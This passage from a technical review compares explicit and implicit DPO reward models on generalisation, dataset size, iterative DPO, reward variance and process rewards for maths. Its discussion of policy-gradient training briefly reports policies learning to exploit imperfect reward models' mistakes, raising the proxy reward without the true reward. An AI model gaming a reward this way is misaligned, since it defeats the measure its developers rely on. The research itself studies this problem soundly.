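The other difference is the reference model, which has no counterpart in an explicit reward. Razin and colleagues removed it and used $\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ as the reward. The implicit model still did worse than the explicit ones on reworded responses and as well or better on new subjects. Removing the reference also removed $\beta$, which made the reward 100 times more sensitive to changes in log-probability, so the experiment did not isolate the reference's effect. In Swamy and colleagues' ranking test on summaries, the implicit model without a reference also did worse than the explicit one, which gives some support.

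Razin and colleagues ran both variants on one network, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with chat training. They also tried other learning rates and values of $\beta$ on this network, and found the same pattern on reworded responses and new subjects.

The check on $\beta$ matters because the default of 0.01 forces the implicit model to change a great deal. Razin and colleagues report a training loss below 0.04 in the chat setting, which requires the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected one's by at least 3.2 on average. Dividing by 0.01 gives a change of 320 in the log-odds between the two responses, a factor of about $10^{139}$. Even spread over two responses of 200 tokens each, this is a change of 0.8 per token, enough to more than double or halve every probability. An explicit model can reach the same loss by adjusting a score that isn't tied to probabilities in this way, so training can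 change the two types of model by different amounts even when their training losses match. A larger $\beta$ requires a proportionally smaller change, and the pattern remained when $\beta$ was increased, so the extreme size of the change probably doesn't cause it.

### Dataset size

The results of Razin and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues differ in two ways. Lin and colleagues found the two types level on familiar data, and Razin and colleagues found a ten-point gap in the chat setting. On unfamiliar data, including a controlled change of prompts, Lin and colleagues' implicit models did worse, whereas those of Razin and colleagues did as well or better on new subjects. The amount of training data is an obvious candidate, but much else differs too:

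| | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 22,000 or more | 2,000 (chat) or 1,000 (maths) |
| Networks | Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B | Six from the Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3 families |
| Passes over the data | One (explicit), two (implicit) | Five |
| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-6}$ (explicit), $10^{-6}$ (implicit) | $10^{-6}$ |
| $\beta$ | 0.03 | 0.01 |
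| Unfamiliar test data | Mainly other chat, question-answering and summary datasets | Maths and code |

Both groups trained on UltraFeedback and tested on held-out pairs from it. Lin and colleagues give its size as 340,000 pairs in one place and about 100,000 in another, but either figure is at least 50 times what Razin and colleagues used. Averaged over networks, the explicit models scored 75.2% with the small sample and 80.5% with the large one, while the implicit models scored 64.6% and 78.8%. The gap shrank from 10.6 points to 1.7, as one would expect if implicit models need more examples, for instance because each token's row has to be learned separately. Shi and colleagues' sample-size experiment with GPT-2 Large also suggests that implicit models need more examples.

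Lin and colleagues' own datasets don't show this trend on familiar data. The implicit models were ahead by an average of 1.2 points on Arena, the smallest dataset (22,000 pairs), but trailed on UltraFeedback, which is several times larger. If size matters, it may matter mainly below about 20,000 pairs, or other differences between the datasets may hide its effect.

More data seems to favour explicit reward models on new subjects. Both groups tested on maths and code from RewardBench, but Lin and colleagues report a single score for its whole Reasoning section. The first row below is a simple average of Razin and colleagues' two scores, and the other rows are for Gemma-2B.

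| Training data | Pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (Razin and colleagues) | 2,000 | 63.4 | 78.4 |
| Arena (Lin and colleagues) | 22,000 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| HH (Lin and colleagues) | 115,000 | 70.3 | 65.0 |
| UltraFeedback (Lin and colleagues) | 100,000 to 340,000 | 83.0 | 71.7 |

The implicit model leads by 15 and 12 points in the two rows with less data and trails by 5 and 11 in the two with more. Four rows with different data, networks and settings are too few to establish a trend, but the two UltraFeedback rows give opposite results on which type transfers better from chat to reasoning. So any claim that implicit models are better on new subjects should be limited to small training sets until someone has tested it on large ones.

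Neither group varied the number of pairs while holding the rest constant. A direct test would train both types on nested samples of UltraFeedback, from 2,000 pairs up to the full set, with the same networks and test sets. It would need one version with a fixed number of passes and another with a fixed number of updates, because 2,000 pairs seen five times and 100,000 pairs seen once differ in repetition as well as variety. Repetition may matter because Razin and colleagues' models had almost memorised their training pairs, which is the situation the theorems about gradient descent describe. One or two passes over a large dataset are less likely to produce such memorisation.

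### Larger and newer networks

All the networks in these matched experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and none has more than 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues used a somewhat larger reference model, with 13 billion parameters, and found that the implicit type did better on small errors.

Newer benchmarks include more recent explicit models but don't match them with implicit ones. On *RMGAP*, the implicit Tulu-3 model's scores varied little by subject: 56.4% on chat, 56.0% on writing, 55.0% on safety and 54.1% on reasoning. The model showed no special strength in reasoning, although the benchmark tests the style of an answer rather than its correctness.

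## What happens when the reward is used to train a model

In iterative DPO, a language model trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, then writes several responses to each prompt in a new set. A reward model scores these responses, and the language model trains with DPO again on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring ones. The updated model then writes the responses for the next round. Both the prompts and the responses differ from the text the reward model trained on, so its mistakes on unfamiliar text carry over into the new labels.

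Lin and colleagues tested whether the type of reward model matters here. They trained an instruction-tuned Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, and a separate explicit reward model on the same data. Starting from the DPO-trained model, they ran two rounds of training with labels from the explicit model and two with labels from the implicit reward. The table shows the length-corrected percentage of responses judged better than GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

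| Stage | Explicit labels | Implicit labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| After DPO on UltraFeedback | 10.09 | 10.09 |
| After one further round | 13.56 | 11.02 |
| After two further rounds | 13.86 | 11.13 |

Explicit labels added 3.8 points and implicit labels 1.0, nearly all of it in the first round. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about one point, and Lin and colleagues report no repeat runs for this experiment. The experiment used one small model from 2024, so it can show that the choice of labeller may affect the final policy, but not how large the effect is for other networks. Worse labels probably explain the smaller gain, but the experiment doesn't confirm this because Lin and colleagues don't report how many of the new pairs each reward model labelled correctly.

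Implicit labels have a further drawback, because the same network generates and scores the first round of responses. Suppose DPO has wrongly made the network less likely to start a response with "My". The implicit reward then gives lower scores to responses that start this way, the new preference pairs repeat the mistake, and the next round of training reinforces it. A separate explicit reward model also makes mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones as the language model.

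### Why the size of a reward matters

Iterative DPO uses only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning by policy gradient also uses their size, because it makes a response more probable in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the gradient for one prompt is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

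where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the policy's own responses. If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this observation into a lower bound on training time. The reward variance for a prompt is the variance of the rewards of responses sampled from the policy, or equivalently half the average squared difference between two such rewards. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least a constant times

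$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start of training}\big)^{-1/3}$$

The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient. This is necessary because a gradient that starts small could still grow quickly once training begins.

Suppose a policy gives three equally likely answers, and one reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, in the correct order. A second model scores them 0.9, −0.5 and −0.4, which puts the last two in the wrong order. The second model's scores have about 6,100 times the variance, so the lower bound on training time is about 18 times higher for the first model. The second model also pushes the policy strongly towards the best answer, and it misorders only two answers that the policy should abandon anyway.

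The paper gives a stronger result for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for every possible response. Training this policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one can work quickly if it gives a high enough reward to one good response. Accuracy matters more when a reward model is only used to pick the best of several samples, because a perfectly accurate one is then always optimal.

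To test the theory, Razin, Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true human preferences. They put the scores of several reward models on a common scale, then used each model to train Pythia-2.8B by policy gradient. One was a version of ArmoRM that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. It was perfectly accurate, yet training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes over the data, one of these imperfect models raised the true reward more than ArmoRM did. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse, as the policy learned to exploit their mistakes.

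These results matter for choosing between explicit and implicit rewards because the explicit models of Razin and colleagues had wider reward margins. After chat training, the average margin on held-out pairs from the same source was 1.014 for explicit models and 0.813 for implicit ones, in standard deviations of each model's rewards.

Explicit reward models could have only a modest advantage in training speed. If the distributions of margins have the same shape, the explicit models have about 1.56 times the variance, which shortens the lower bound on training time by only 14%. The bound doesn't predict actual training time. The margins also come from responses in a dataset, whereas the theorem concerns responses sampled from the policy. None of the policy-gradient experiments compared explicit with implicit rewards, so it is still an inference that explicit models would make true reward rise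 faster.

Wide margins can also do harm if the ranking is poor. Razin, Wang and colleagues compared four public reward models and found that RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

### Rewards for unfinished responses

A single score for a long mathematical solution doesn't show which step went wrong, so a process reward model scores each step. Training an explicit one normally requires a label for every step. One automatic method labels a step by continuing the partial solution several times and counting how often the continuations reach the right answer. Ten steps with eight continuations each require 80 extra samples per problem. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) report that this approach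 takes 38.8 times the computation of training a model on whole-response labels.

An implicit reward avoids these labels because it is already a sum over tokens. The sum over the first $t$ tokens serves as the value of the partial response, and the change in value over a step serves as that step's reward. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}=\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_1,\dots,y_t\big]$$

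The expectation is over the reference model's possible continuations of the first $t$ tokens. Since $e^{r/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the full response, averaging it over these continuations gives the ratio for the first $t$ tokens times the total probability that $\pi_\theta$ assigns to all continuations. That total is one, so only the ratio for the first $t$ tokens remains.

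The right-hand side is the soft value function from Shi and colleagues' analysis. It lies between the average and the highest reward of the possible continuations. If half the continuations earn +1 and half earn −1, the value is 0.05 with $\beta=10$, 0.43 with $\beta=1$ and 0.97 with $\beta=0.05$. Yuan and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$. If rewards were this size, a partial solution with an even chance of failure would score almost as well as one certain to succeed.

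Implicit reward models learned from 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each, labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. They then picked the best of up to 64 sampled solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark. They outperformed a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels steps by sampling, while using less than 1/38 of its training data. Adding step labels did not improve them further. Learning to pick good solutions did not make the models better at writing them, which fits the evidence from Hamiltonian cycles.

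(*Implicit* has a broader meaning in some of this literature. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) applies it to any method that infers step rewards without step labels, whether or not the reward comes from a probability ratio.)

However, the identity holds for any pair of language models, trained or not, so it guarantees that the step rewards are consistent with the model's total reward but not that either is right. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* identifies the resulting weakness as a mismatch between training and use, because training constrains only the total reward for a complete response, but users then use the separate step rewards. If a correct two-step solution has a total reward of 2, its steps could score 1 and 1, or 3 and −1, and the training loss would be the same. Knowing the rewards of all possible responses would determine how to divide the total between steps, but a dataset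 contains only a few of those responses. The model can therefore assign credit to formatting or any other feature that happens to accompany correct answers.

### Training every partial response

The paper's remedy keeps the probability ratio and changes the objective. It defines the score of the first $t$ tokens as an average instead of a sum:

$$\bar v_t=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

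For a response of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\sigma(\bar v_t-m)\ \text{ if the final answer is correct,}\qquad-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\sigma(-\bar v_t-m)\ \text{ if it is wrong.}$$

Every partial response thus gets the final answer's label, and the positive margin $m$ pushes the scores for success and failure apart. With the paper's settings of $\beta=10$ and $m=5$, a correct solution reaches the margin when its tokens have become about 65% more probable on average.

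The score is meant to estimate the chance of eventual success, not the correctness of each step. Some labels are misleading, because a solution can contain an early mistake and still succeed, but over many samples a partial solution that usually fails should mostly receive the failure label.

The experiments compare this prefix-trained model with an ordinary DPO reward and with Q-RM, which the paper classes as explicit. In the ranking test, each reward model picks the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by the same kind of policy that produced its training responses. In the error-finding test, ProcessBench, each model must locate wrong steps in solutions with an unfamiliar format. The table gives average accuracy for ranking and average F1 score, out of 100, for error-finding.

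| Network | Ranking: Q-RM | Ranking: DPO | Ranking: prefix-trained | Errors: Q-RM | Errors: DPO | Errors: prefix-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.1 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 38.2 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.3 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.3 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

The ordinary implicit reward scores half a point lower than Q-RM on average in ranking and nearly five points lower in error-finding. The new objective removes that deficit, but its advantage over Q-RM is less than one point on three of the four networks. The error-finding test changes the task as well as the format, so it doesn't isolate a dependence on wording.

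The results also don't fully establish the paper's explanation. Training fits the average over the whole partial response, but the scores in the table come from the sum over the current step alone. Scoring the Qwen3-0.6B model by the sum over everything so far lowered its F1 from 39.1 to 32.1. Neither sum is the quantity that training fits, so part of the improvement may come from something other than a closer match between training and use.

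The paper also used the rewards to train policies on maths and code problems whose answers a program can check. The baseline was GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt, with the result of the program's check as the only reward. Adding DPO's implicit rewards lowered average accuracy on maths benchmarks for two of the four networks and raised it for the other two. Adding the prefix-trained rewards raised it for all four, by amounts ranging from 0.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B to 2.8 points for Qwen3-8B.

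Another method also updates likely tokens that the policy didn't sample, using the reward model's score for each. It added between 0.1 and 1.4 points. But the scores for single tokens predict correctness poorly. Over 2,500 possible continuations, the change in value from one token had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether a sampled completion was correct. The paper uses these scores for small local adjustments and still relies on the checker for the final outcome.

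### What the remedies cost

A separate explicit reward model needs its own training run and takes up memory alongside the policy, but it needs no new labels. It has the broadest evidence behind it for chat, including the rewording experiments and the iterative DPO result. An implicit reward needs no separate training run because DPO has already trained the network that supplies it, but scoring a response takes a pass through both that network and the reference model, which doubles the compute. Yuan and colleagues found that they could drop the reference model with little or no loss of accuracy when the network had already had preference training, at least on their maths task.

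A generative verifier can score a response with one pass through one network. It needs more compute if it writes a critique before giving a verdict. Its rankings were robust to rewording, but Razin and colleagues didn't use it to train a policy, so their results don't show how well it works as a training signal.

Fresh labels address a different problem, which is that any reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. In the experiments with ArmoRM as the true reward, Razin, Wang and colleagues replaced some of the original preference pairs with newly labelled pairs from the starting policy. The table shows the effect on the resulting reward models.

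| Share of prompts with fresh pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the original kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

Replacing three quarters of the pairs brought nearly all the benefit and lost only three points on the original kind of response. Replacing the last quarter lost another ten points. The labels cost little here because ArmoRM supplied them, but human judges would have to be paid for each new batch.

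When a program can check answers, it can supply fresh labels for updating the reward model throughout training. But *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* found that with simple updates on Llama-3.2-1B, the reward model's accuracy soon fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. It attributes this to imbalanced labels, since nearly all the new answers are correct on easy problems and wrong on hard ones. Giving more weight to the rarer outcome and adjusting for each problem's difficulty made the updates stable. On Qwen3-0.6B, these corrections raised the policy's average accuracy from 15.4% to 16.7%.

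The changed implicit objective is attractive in such settings because it needs only final-answer labels and works with frequent updates. The evidence for it is narrower than the evidence for explicit models. All the reported tests are in mathematics, the networks have at most 8 billion parameters, and the accuracy figures come without any measure of variation between runs. For chat, where no program can check the answer, the method would need another source of labels. The reward is also still a sum of token log-ratios, so it may remain sensitive to rewording. A direct test would compare the prefix-trained model with an explicit one trained on the same data, using solutions paraphrased without changing their correctness.
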